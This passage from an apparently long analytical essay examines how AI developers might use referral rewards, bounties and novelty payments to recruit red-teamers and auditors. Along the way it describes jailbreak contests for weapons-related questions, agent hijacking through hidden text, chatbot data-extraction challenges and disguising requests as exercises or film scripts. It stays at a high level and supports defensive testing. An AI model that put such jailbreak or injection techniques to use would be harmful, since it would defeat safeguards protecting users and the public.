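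If Ana receives a share of Ben's earnings for as long as he works, she gains when the developer renews his contract. If she is an evaluator too, both of them have a reason not to upset the developer. A one-off payment, or a share with a low cap like Mercor's, ends her financial interest in his contract early. A reward based on the quality of Ben's work doesn't reward pleasing the developer, as long as the score doesn't depend on whether he judges the model safe, but Ana then can't review that work impartially. Paying everyone in the referral chain gives more people this conflict of interest. In a chain as long as the balloon hunt's longest, 13 people could have a financial interest in one evaluator's score.

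Friends can also share blind spots, even if no one is paid for a referral. Suppose two evaluators each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same methods half of the time, and then always get the same result, both miss it about 20% of the time. An organiser that wants a second opinion should therefore not ask the first evaluator to recommend someone.

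The same closeness may be an advantage in joint work. In another experiment, Pallais and Sands asked pairs of workers to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement. Each partner saw a different requirement, so they had to share what they knew. Referred workers did substantially better when paired with their own recruiters than with someone else's. A developer could let friends design tests together and ask people outside their referral chain to check the results.

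### Auditors by the end of December

Demand for outside evaluators is about to grow. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

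Referrals could produce names quickly. The MIT team gathered thousands of people in a few days, and referred freelancers on oDesk were about eleven times as likely as others to apply. But four weeks is too short to judge a new auditor's work, so any reward for quality would have to come later. If the companies all approach the same small group of specialists, a referral reward may also mostly move auditors from one company to another.

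A company's own safety staff may be best placed to suggest an auditor, because they already know others in the field. Paying them for suggestions would give them a financial interest in who inspects their work. Climate CoLab barred its staff from winning the Social Network Prize, and an AI company could apply the same rule while still accepting unpaid suggestions. It could also leave the choice of auditor to directors who don't run the company. Each of the six aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

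## How bug hunters and red-teamers respond to money

An organiser with an extra $1,000 can promise it to whoever introduces the finder, or add it to the finder's prize. The larger prize is simpler to run, because nobody has to track referral links or check for fake recruits. It may also attract better people, depending on how they respond to money. The best evidence on that comes from software security.

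### Google's 2024 reward increase

Google pays outsiders for security bugs through several programmes. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in one of the main programmes, where they had hardly changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive products stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Google researchers Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They counted 957 distinct bugs from 487 people, excluding those from special grants or events.

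The number of bugs rose 37%, from about 35 a month to 48, while the average reward rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a reward elasticity of 0.21. At that rate, doubling the average reward brings in about a fifth more bugs.

The response was much stronger for the most valuable bugs. In the table, the highest tier covers the products where a flaw could do the most widespread damage. Severity describes how serious the attack itself is, and high merit is a mark that Google's reviewers give to exceptional reports. The groups overlap. (The monthly counts and the reward increase for the highest tier follow from other figures in the paper.)

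| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Highest tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity estimate of 7.24 is based on very few bugs, roughly six in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six. If hunters had found four more in the first period, the estimate would have been about 4. Even at the bottom of the interval, 2.20, findings rose more than twice as fast as rewards. For high-merit reports, the interval runs from a weak response to a very strong one.

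### How much of the rise was due to the money

Bug reports might have been increasing anyway, so Wang and colleagues fitted one trend to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two when the rewards increased. For the highest tier, the gap was 2.3 bugs a month, and chance alone would produce one that large about 3% of the time. For all bugs together, the gap was 10 a month, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the reward increase may not have raised the total.

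They also looked at two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. In these programmes, 199 people found 367 bugs, and no type of bug became significantly more common. This makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation.

Other changes at Google make the effect of the higher rewards harder to isolate. In October 2024 the company moved its Cloud products, the source of about 40% of earlier bugs, into a separate programme, which may have drawn attention to the higher rewards. Without the Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappears, although the highest-tier and high-merit bugs still became more common. A large grant to a few top researchers that December may also have diverted them from their usual bug hunting.

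Google also redrew its reward table in July. The top column changed from applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account to the most sensitive domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers graded older bugs by the older definitions, part of the jump in the highest tier comes from the change in definitions. The increase in high-merit reports avoids this problem because that mark doesn't depend on the table's columns.

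Another weakness of the elasticities is that they use the average sum Google paid, which depends on which bugs people find. In the two programmes with unchanged rewards, the average payment still rose by 76%. The 177% rise in the main programme is therefore partly a result of hunters finding better bugs, as well as a cause of it.

The figures also don't show what would happen if every company raised its rewards. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no major competitor did so in the second half of 2024, so hunters may have shifted some of their effort from other companies' programmes. Hunters may also run short of bugs to find. Highest-tier and high-merit findings seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier bugs, although AI tools and new competing bounties had also changed the market by then.

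### Few extra newcomers, but some very good ones

After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent in their first report each month, and most of them never found a real bug. But a small group of the newcomers found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive ones had come from another Google programme. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable bugs, so the higher rewards also changed what they looked for.

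Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals from people who find bugs by chance. Professionals earn much of their income from bug hunting, so a higher reward can persuade them to switch companies or attempt harder targets. Someone who notices a flaw while using Google Maps needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but won't start hunting for bugs if the top reward triples. The data fit this account but don't prove it. The productive newcomers might have been more skilled than earlier ones, or they might have worked harder because the pay was better.

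For an AI developer, this is evidence that a larger prize can recruit experts without any referral payments. Bounties alone can also reach people in many countries. Google paid 632 people in 68 countries in 2023. But the experts who responded in 2024 probably already followed bounties, or knew people who did. A higher reward at Google would probably not have reached someone like the lawyer from Melbourne who topped Gray Swan's rankings. If referral payments have an advantage, it should be greatest among able people who don't yet think of themselves as bug hunters. The Google study can't test this, because it didn't record how the newcomers had heard of the programme.

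### Paying for new kinds of failure

A developer may also want to influence what its red-teamers look for. Bounties that pay only for the first report of a flaw already give people some reason to avoid flaws that others have found, but participants usually can't see which flaws those are. The developer could instead score each finding for novelty as soon as it is submitted and base the payment on that score.

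*Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports two preregistered experiments on this idea, run in April and July 2025. The first had 521 participants and the second had 554, all Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies. They tried to get a small language model with weak safeguards to produce harassing text. Each participant had three chats, and a bonus depended on the best answer in each chat.

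An automatic classifier scored every answer from 0 to 1 for harassment. Another program scored it for novelty by measuring how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar answer anyone in the same group had already obtained in another chat. A randomly chosen control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus in proportion to it. The other participants saw both scores, and their bonus depended on the product of the two.

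An answer that scored 0.8 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty would earn 80% of the basic bonus in the control group, but only 24% in the novelty group of the first experiment. People in the novelty group might have tried less hard because they expected less money. To avoid this, the second experiment added 1 to every novelty score before multiplying it by the harassment score. The same answer would then earn 104% of the basic bonus, and the novelty rule could not reduce anyone's pay.

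The novelty group did worse in both experiments. The averages in the table use one answer from each chat, the one with the highest product of harassment and novelty.

| Experiment and group | Harassment | Novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, control | 0.222 | 0.370 | 0.092 |
| First, paid for novelty too | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.072 |
| Second, control | 0.241 | 0.354 | 0.097 |
| Second, paid for novelty too | 0.187 | 0.358 | 0.079 |

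Harassment scores fell by 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, while novelty barely changed. The fall in harassment is statistically clear, but the fall in the product of the two scores is less so, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both significant, but the second meets only a looser standard than the usual 5%. At the least, the results don't support the prediction that paying for novelty would raise the product. Lower pay probably doesn't explain the results, since the second experiment's novelty group did worse even though its rule paid more for any given answer.

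The payments did change what people tried. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an earlier draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), reports that the novelty group wrote slightly more varied messages and explored different subjects from the control group. But the model's answers were not consistently more varied. The draft suggests that participants may have had similar ideas about what would count as new, so they moved away from the familiar subjects in similar ways. They could see from a novelty score that an answer resembled earlier ones, but not which subjects nobody had tried.

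The draft also compares how much novel harassment, as measured by the product, the organiser got per euro of bonus. The novelty group produced more per euro than the control group in the first experiment and less in the second. The first result largely follows from the payment rule, because the novelty group's bonus was the product times a fixed sum. An organiser that pays only for what it measures will get more of it per euro, even if participants produce less of it overall.

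Novelty payments look better when the comparison excludes answers with very little harassment. Among the remaining answers, the novelty group's were consistently more novel, and at some cut-off points they also had a higher average product. This might mean that people who can already break the model respond well to novelty payments, or only that different kinds of people or attempts passed the cut-off in each group. Rehse and colleagues conclude that choosing skilled red-teamers remains essential, and suggest that participants look for new subjects first and then concentrate on harmful answers.

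Paying for originality has worked better in creative writing, which is an easier task. In the preregistered trial *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, people wrote with help from an AI model, and those rewarded for originality produced a more diverse collection of texts than those rewarded for quality alone. Writers can produce something unusual just by deciding to, but a red-teamer's unusual idea also has to get past the safeguards.

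The participants in the red-teaming experiments were mostly not experts. They spent a little over half an hour on the task and earned between £6 and £10 an hour on average, so professionals working for weeks on a frontier model could respond differently. The results suggest that a developer running a referral scheme should pay for novelty only after it has found people who can do the basic task, because paying beginners to be original is unlikely to make up for recruiting the wrong people.

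### What AI developers pay for jailbreaks

Most jailbreak bounties set a fixed challenge and give the main prize to the first person who completes it. One of the best documented is Anthropic's February 2025 contest, described in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Each of the contest's eight levels had a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the model's safeguards were meant to block. The contest offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on every level, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with several different jailbreaks.

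The contest lasted about a week, and 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the model. Four teams passed all the levels and received a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and the other two used several methods.

The prize money averages about $162 per participant. That would pay for about two hours of work at the $70 to $84 an hour that Mercor advertises for an AI safety red-teamer. The average participant had nearly 900 interactions, which would take about 15 hours at a minute each. Anthropic therefore got a lot of testing for its money, most of it from people who won nothing. A few people may have accounted for many of the interactions. Many participants may have taken part for fun or reputation, and they might not respond to a higher prize as Google's professionals did.

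Anthropic's next bounty, later in 2025, offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. Anthropic asked for jailbreaks that would get the system to help with the same kinds of weapon.

OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties for biology. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered a top prize of $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to pass the vetting described earlier and sign a confidentiality agreement. The second, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), set a ten-level challenge for a newer model that September.

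In 2026, the terms became more generous. The April round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and turned the bounty into a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. People can now apply at any time, so a red-teamer who hears about it late can still join.

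OpenAI's changes don't replicate the Google study. The questions and the models changed along with the prize, and the confidentiality agreement covers the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra money brought in better testers. When a prize goes to the first person to succeed, raising it also attracts strong rivals, who make each participant less likely to be paid. Google's rewards mostly avoid this problem because they cover many different bugs, whereas a red-teamer who finds the second universal jailbreak may receive only a discretionary award, or nothing.

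Paying for each finding according to its seriousness would avoid having a single winner. In 2026, Anthropic began accepting reports of jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity help from its Claude Fable 5 model, and published a draft scale for rating them. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be used, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

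The announcement doesn't attach money to the ratings. If a developer did, the last criterion would make a jailbreak worth more after a leak, because a jailbreak scores zero on it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is already public. The criterion makes sense as a measure of danger, but the developer could leave it out when calculating the reward.

OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security bugs, which is separate from its biology programme, already pays more for more serious bugs. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical bugs, on average. According to Pogorelec, critical flaws in its main products can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The loyalty bonus rises through five tiers, which fits Google's experience that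 a few people find many of the best bugs, but it gives less to newcomers, including those referred by a friend. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days so that people who had reported bugs promptly didn't miss the increase.

The largest recent public competition on Gray Swan's Arena offered $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It opened on 20 October 2026, with new tasks scheduled each week until 2 November. Participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding text in material the agents would read. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, but Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep members engaged. The relaunched site adds beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions, training certificates, and a route for top performers into paid testing.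 Gray Swan apparently doesn't expect prize money alone to produce enough red-teamers.

Higher rewards can also attract reports that waste the organiser's time. In 2025 AI tools made it easy to write plausible but worthless bug reports, and Wang and colleagues say the load on reviewers sometimes became critical. The code-hosting site GitHub responded in July 2026 by splitting its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A private programme must choose its members, and one way is to use recommendations from trusted participants.

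### Referral rewards for bug hunters

None of these AI bounties appears to pay for introducing another tester. Bounty platforms do pay for referrals, but often for referrals of customers. Bugcrowd's *Hacker Referral Program* pays a hacker who brings in a company 5% of the first year's contract value if the company buys a managed bounty, and 2% if it buys a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system.

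HackenProof, a platform that specialises in blockchain software, has tried a one-level referral reward for testers. Its chief executive, Matviiv, announced the two-month experiment in an undated post, *The referral program is live*. Whenever a recruit submitted a valid bug, HackenProof would pay the referrer 5% of the reward from its own funds, so the recruit would still receive the full reward. A $100,000 bug would earn the referrer $5,000.

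Matviiv said HackenProof would keep the scheme if it succeeded, but the post gives no results. HackenProof's help page, *Referral Program*, now describes rewards for people who bring in client projects. The company may have dropped payments for testers, though it could also be running both.

The terms are still a useful model, because the reward depends on valid findings and doesn't reduce the finder's prize. At the average reward that Google paid after its increase, though, 5% would be only about $209 per bug, and most new bug hunters never find one. If Gita and her friends were equally good and all competing for one prize, a 5% reward would give her a reason to tell them only if more than 20 people were already searching, compared with more than two under the halving rule. The difference matters less on a platform with many separate targets, where a friend's success doesn't usually reduce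 her own chance of a prize.

As with the Climate CoLab prize, the small percentage gives people little reason to cheat. HackenProof threatened to ban anyone who exploited the scheme and take away their rewards, so referring their own second account would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 1 in 21. Existing users also couldn't add a referrer, so a cheat would have to start again with a new account.

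Mercor's *Know great people?* page advertises between $250 and $15,000 per referral, depending on the role. The red-teaming jobs mentioned earlier are towards the bottom of that range. Mercor also claims that referred people are ten times as likely to get hired. That could be because referrers choose well, or because they mostly put forward people who already meet the requirements of an advertised job. In either case, the hiring rate doesn't measure how well the recruits do the work.

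Even a one-level scheme needs safeguards, as Mercor's rules show. Referrers must prove their identity before they get any money, and anyone caught referring themselves loses both accounts. Recruits can also reject the person who claims to have referred them. The referrer then has five working days to produce written evidence that the two had been in touch and that the recruit had acknowledged the referral, so unanswered messages don't count. Without this evidence, the referrer loses the reward, and nobody else can claim one for that recruit.

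That last rule removes one reason for dishonesty, because a recruit can't disown a real recruiter and then sell the referral to somebody else. But a genuine recruiter can also lose the reward because of a false claim. Mercor lets each person make up to 100 referrals a day, so some referrers may know their recruits only slightly. An organiser that paid the whole chain would face the same disputes at every link. If it asked for evidence only after somebody won, people might have lost the messages by then, and each would have money at stake.

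## What changes when the thing sought is a jailbreak

The balloon hunt suited referral payments mostly because of the task itself, not the payment rule. Anyone could recognise a balloon, and everyone knew there were ten. A reported location was either right or wrong, publicity did no harm, and only people could do the searching. A search for jailbreaks differs in all these ways, though some of the differences are smaller than they first seem.

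### Unequal skill

Finding a jailbreak takes skill as well as luck, unlike spotting a balloon. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal hidden data. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one challenge. Almost all of them (213) solved the easiest challenge, but only 74 solved the last, which took several steps.

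Bozdemir and colleagues describe a divided field in which about a third of the players solved everything and many solved very little. Their figures support only the first half of that. The median player solved ten of the 11 challenges. Seventy-two people solved them all, and another 51 solved everything except the last one. Moderate skill was therefore common among these players, and the large gap appeared only on the hardest task. (The other 287 registrants solved nothing, but the paper doesn't separate those who tried and failed from those who never started.)

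How many people an organiser must recruit depends heavily on how hard the task is. If a third of recruits can do it, a random group of six has a 91% chance of including at least one who can. In Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak contest, four teams among 339 participants passed every level, or about one for every 85 people. At that rate, the organiser would need about 194 recruits for a 90% chance. With five people per seed, as in the balloon hunt, that means about 39 seeds.

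But chances in the balloon hunt were unequal too. Only people near Katy, Texas, could see the balloon there, and the referrals worked because they reached people in the right places. Referrals could reach people with the right skills in the same way, and would then need far fewer than 194 recruits. This would be harder, though, because most people know where their friends live but few know whether a friend can jailbreak a model, and the friend may not know either.

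A short trial could help, since half of the 217 players solved their first challenge within about 20 minutes of starting one. But the trial would need a hard task as well as an easy one, because only one of the 93 players who solved fewer than ten challenges solved the last one.

### An unknown number of jailbreaks

The MIT team could promise $4,000 per balloon because there were exactly ten balloons and the prize was $40,000. A developer that makes the same offer for every jailbreak can't know how much it will owe or when it has found them all.

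The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also varies between models and over time. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to see what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fredrikson told Kahn that when the Arena opened in 2024, clever red-teamers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and that developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

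A developer can cap its costs by setting a fixed challenge, as OpenAI does with its biology questions, and offering one main prize. But it learns little from a single success about how many other methods would work.

A method that ecologists use to count animals could help estimate how many kinds of jailbreak remain unfound. Suppose one group of testers finds 20 kinds, and a second group, working separately, finds 15, including ten of the first group's 20. The second group found half of the first group's kinds, so it probably found about half of all kinds, which puts the total near 30. The two groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

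Referrals can make this estimate too low. If the second group consists of friends of the first who use the same methods, 14 of their 15 finds might be repeats. The same calculation then gives a total of about 21, which is the number the two groups have already found, and the developer would wrongly conclude that there were no more jailbreaks to find. The developer should therefore compare groups that grew from unrelated seeds.

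### Deciding what counts as a find

Checking a balloon report meant finding out whether a balloon was there. With a jailbreak, the organiser must also decide whether the model's answer is harmful enough to matter. OpenAI's examples of trivial jailbreaks include getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. According to SecurityWeek, Google asks users to use tools inside its products, rather than its AI bounty, to report problems with what a model writes.

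The attack must also work more than once, because models often answer the same input differently. OpenAI requires an attack that takes over a user's agent to succeed at least half the time. A check with only a few tries can easily get this wrong. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten tries, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of a hundred.

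A contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacking convention showed how much evidence judges may want. Participants had to show that an open model behaved worse than its documentation claimed. A researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found eight prompts that led the model to give false legal information, including summaries of laws that don't exist. The judges wanted 20 prompts before they would consider the submission for a higher prize. The submission later won the award for the best single submission. The hardest tier required hundreds of sample answers. The organisers also began to require English, because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

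Much of this work can be done in advance or by machine. Experts can write the harmful requests before the search starts, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and software can repeat an attack hundreds of times. Agreed standards would also help. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one used for software flaws. The criteria listed in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft scale.

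Reviewers will still have some discretion over payment, and this weakens a referral scheme in particular. A balloon hunter could work out the exact reward before telling a friend. At Google, most reports lead to no bug, and reviewers raise or lower the final payment according to the quality of the report and the limits of the attack, as Wang and colleagues explain. A person three steps up the referral chain would have to guess both the finder's chances and the reviewers' decision.

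### Duplicate reports and referral chains

Two reports of the same balloon give the same location, so the MIT team could pay whoever reported it first. But two jailbreaks can exploit the same weakness even if they have no words in common. Google's reviewers merge bugs they trace to one underlying problem, and a single report can contain several bugs. So one find may not correspond to one report, one finder or one referral chain.

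Suppose Chloe, whom Ben recruited, reports a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a school exercise. A week later Jonas, from a different referral chain, reports one that disguises it as a film script. If the developer decides that both exploit the same weakness, it pays only Chloe's chain. Otherwise it pays both. Under the halving rule, with $4,000 per find and three people in each chain, Jonas and his two recruiters would share $3,500. The developer saves that sum by calling his report a duplicate, so it has a reason to do so in doubtful cases.

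It could split the reward between the two chains instead, but then Chloe could increase her side's share by giving a friend another variant to submit. Paying only the first reporter avoids this, though it encourages people to submit hasty, thin reports. The CSET researcher who had to go back for 12 more prompts could have lost the reward to someone who submitted a worse version sooner.

The fairest arrangement is probably to let someone independent of the developer decide disputed cases, and to publish a description of each weakness once the developer has fixed it. Participants could then check past decisions without learning about weaknesses that attackers could still use.

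### Why people keep partial findings to themselves

A balloon hunter either had seen a balloon or hadn't. Red-teamers often have part of an answer, such as a trick that gets past one filter but not the next. Two people with different parts could succeed sooner by combining them, but each has a reason not to share.

Chen, Nissim and Waggoner, in *Fair Information Sharing for Treasure Hunting*, model this with pirates on an island. Each pirate has a map that narrows the treasure down to a set of equally likely spots, and each can dig up one spot a day. Whoever finds the treasure keeps it. If two pirates dig in random order, the one with the worse map wins with probability

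(spots on the better map) / (2 × spots on the worse map)

Suppose Kira's map has 20 spots, Liam's has 40, and 12 spots appear on both. Liam wins with probability 20/80, or 25%, and Kira with probability 75%. If she shows him her map, he will dig only in the 12 shared spots, and her chance falls to 30%. Even if they swap maps, each has a 50% chance, so Kira still does better by keeping hers secret.

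The proposed solution is a binding contract. Both pirates give their maps to the captain, who divides the 12 shared spots in proportion to their original chances of winning, nine for Kira and three for Liam. Kira still wins 75% of the time, but the average search falls from nearly nine days to just over four. Chen, Nissim and Waggoner prove that if everyone else reports honestly, each searcher has the best chance of winning by doing the same. A searcher may lose slightly by joining, but the loss approaches zero as the maps get larger.

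The contract depends on assumptions that don't fit jailbreaks very well. It assumes that every map has the treasure somewhere on it, but a red-teamer's promising trick may not produce a jailbreak. It also assumes that the captain can stop people from digging outside their own spots. A developer could refuse to pay for a jailbreak found in somebody else's share of the search, but it would have trouble defining the shares.

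The developer could more easily buy partial findings. A red-teamer would submit an unfinished method, and the developer would pay for it if a later jailbreak used it. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success are a small step in that direction. Referral rewards also help a little, because a recruiter earns something when a recruit succeeds and so has a reason to pass tricks down the chain. But the halving rule gives no one a reason to share with people in other chains. A developer that pays for partial findings must also divide the reward for one jailbreak among several chains.

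### Vetting and secrecy

Developers vet testers and bind them to secrecy because, unlike information about the balloons, a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model is not safe to share. OpenAI asked applicants to its first biology bounty for their affiliation, a track record and a 150-word plan, and its confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and message. Kahn reports that Gray Swan sometimes gives testers models without safeguards, but only in private arenas where vetted participants have signed confidentiality agreements.

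The search for testers can be public. OpenAI, for example, announces its biology bounty and the prizes on its public website. A developer could therefore accept referrals from anyone but allow only vetted people to test.

Letting everyone refer, including people who haven't passed vetting, would produce longer chains than letting only vetted people refer. Suppose 100 vetted people start a search, each participant recruits 0.8 others on average, and half of the recruits pass vetting. If everyone can refer, the search reaches 500 people, of whom 300 can test. If only vetted people can refer, each tester brings in an average of 0.4 new testers, and the search ends with 167 testers.

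Open referral would also be faster. If vetting takes two weeks and each person must pass before inviting the next, a chain of five people takes ten weeks. Letting people pass on the invitation without being vetted means only the last person has to wait, which cuts the delay to two weeks, though that is still far longer than the balloon hunt took.

Confidentiality also complicates payment. Recruiters can't see what their recruits found, so they must trust the developer to tell them when they have earned something. A payment also reveals that somebody below them in the referral chain has broken the model, possibly before the developer has fixed it. The developer could withhold all payments until the fix is in place.

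Vetting by affiliation and experience would exclude many of the outsiders whom referrals are meant to reach. One remedy is to let people qualify through work on less dangerous tasks. A lawyer with no background in security could get in that way. GitHub (2026) qualifies researchers through their work in its security bounty, where one critical finding or seven minor ones admit them to a private programme that pays three to four times as much at most levels of severity.

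### The law on multi-level payments

Payments that run up a chain of recruits look a little like a pyramid scheme. In the United States, the usual legal test comes from the Federal Trade Commission's 1975 Koscot decision. Under that test, a scheme is illegal if participants pay for the right to sell a product and the right to earn recruitment rewards that don't depend on sales to real customers. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans schemes in which consumers pay for the chance to earn money mainly by introducing others.

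Both rules include a payment to join, which a free red-teaming scheme doesn't have. Under the halving rule, the rewards also depend on a real find and come from the organiser's money. A flat fee per sign-up, like the one in the Tag Challenge, is less clearly outside the rules because it rewards recruitment alone, but joining is still free.

Lawmakers had sales schemes in mind, so we can only infer how their rules apply to a bounty. Some countries have broader rules. China, for instance, also restricts paying people according to what the recruits below them sell. An organiser that recruits worldwide would need legal advice in more than one country and would have to handle tax and sanctions checks for everyone it pays, including people who only passed on a link.

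### AI tools and the flood of reports

In the 2009 balloon challenge, each new recruit was another person who could look for balloons. Today, AI tools can look for software flaws and write the reports, and at first this mostly made more work for the people who read them. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated at a conference in early 2026 that the share of security reports that were real had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a convincing report about a function that didn't exist, which included faked debugger output.

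Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't help much either, because they could open new accounts. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January.

Then the reports improved. By April about 15% to 16% were real, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although almost all showed signs of AI use. There were also about twice as many reports as in 2025, when the number had already more than doubled. So for every 100 reports curl had read in earlier years to learn of about 17 real flaws, it now had to read at least 400 to learn of about 62. The improvement could be due to better tools, the end of the bounty or both. A few days after the bounty closed, Stenberg had seen little sign that closing it made a difference.

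Other programmes also cut back or changed their terms in 2026:

- HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software, because AI was producing reports faster than people could deal with them, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) describes.
- GitHub told researchers to include a working demonstration of the flaw. In July it limited newcomers to its public programme to four reports until they had established a record.
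- Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty on 1 October, after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid. It promised an update in early 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.
- Google also reduced some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, but kept a top reward of $250,000 for a complete attack. SecurityWeek reports that it still expected to pay more in total than its record $17.1 million in 2025.

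Paying people to bring in more reporters could worsen the flood of reports, but referrals could also help control it. An organiser that limits newcomers to four reports could raise the limit for anyone a trusted tester recommends, and stop accepting that tester's recommendations if the reports are worthless. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and giving $20 back if it is valid. Combined with multi-level referral rewards, such a charge would bring back the kind of payment that matters under pyramid-scheme laws.

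AI tools also reduce what an extra recruit contributes. If ten recruits run the same tool on the same model, they try mostly the same attacks. The curl project already gets very detailed duplicate reports. The MIT team's proof shows that people would still have a reason to recruit under the halving rule, but the developer would do better to run the tool itself. The developer also has little need to offer a $4,000 reward for jailbreaks in a model that an attacker can break for under $300.

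People still add the most when they know something that the tool's other users don't. Stenberg found more than 100 bugs with AI tools, but said a clever person had to decide which discoveries were real and important. The CSET researcher concluded that a test of legal advice needs lawyers to design it and grade the answers. Some tests also measure people directly. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating how long a novice would need to get past a model's safeguards, which requires a developer to time human testers, even if they use AI.

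### The tasks closest to finding balloons

Referral payments fit better when the organiser is looking for a kind of person, such as someone who can test in languages that the developer's staff can't read. The table compares that search with the other two.

| | Balloon | Jailbreak | Speaker of a rare language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can succeed | Anyone nearby | A few skilled people, hard to recognise | Speakers, whose friends usually know |
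| Number wanted | Ten | Unknown | Set by the organiser |
| Checking | Is the balloon there? | Harm, repeatability and duplicates | A conversation with another speaker |
| Effect of publicity | Harmless | Safe for the call, but not for the findings | Harmless |
| What AI can do | Nothing in 2009 | Much of the search | Translate, though the organiser can't check the result |

If the developer wants two speakers of each of ten languages and sets aside $1,000 in referral rewards for each place, it will spend at most $20,000 on rewards. People who don't speak Quechua lose nothing by telling a friend who does, so the rivalry that kept Gita quiet doesn't arise. The language test should be a live conversation, because an applicant could use AI to pass a written one.

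The need extends to widely spoken languages, since the DEF CON judges had trouble with Japanese and Korean. It also includes specialists in narrow fields, such as pension law or the chemistry of a particular group of poisons. Colleagues usually know who these specialists are, but checking their expertise takes longer than a conversation, and the chemist would need vetting before testing anything dangerous.

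But speaking Quechua doesn't make someone good at jailbreaking, so a developer could pair each speaker with an experienced red-teamer. The red-teamer would design the attacks, and the speaker would translate them into natural Quechua and judge the model's answers.

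## What each payment rule buys: cost against coverage

The most exact results on what paying for introductions can achieve come from diffusion auctions. In a diffusion auction, the seller knows only a few of the possible buyers, and everyone else hears of the sale only if somebody who already knows about it invites them. Buyers would rather not invite rivals, so the seller has to reward them for it. A seller would like its rule for choosing the winner and setting the payments to have four properties:

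- Efficiency: the item goes to whoever values it most, anywhere in the network.
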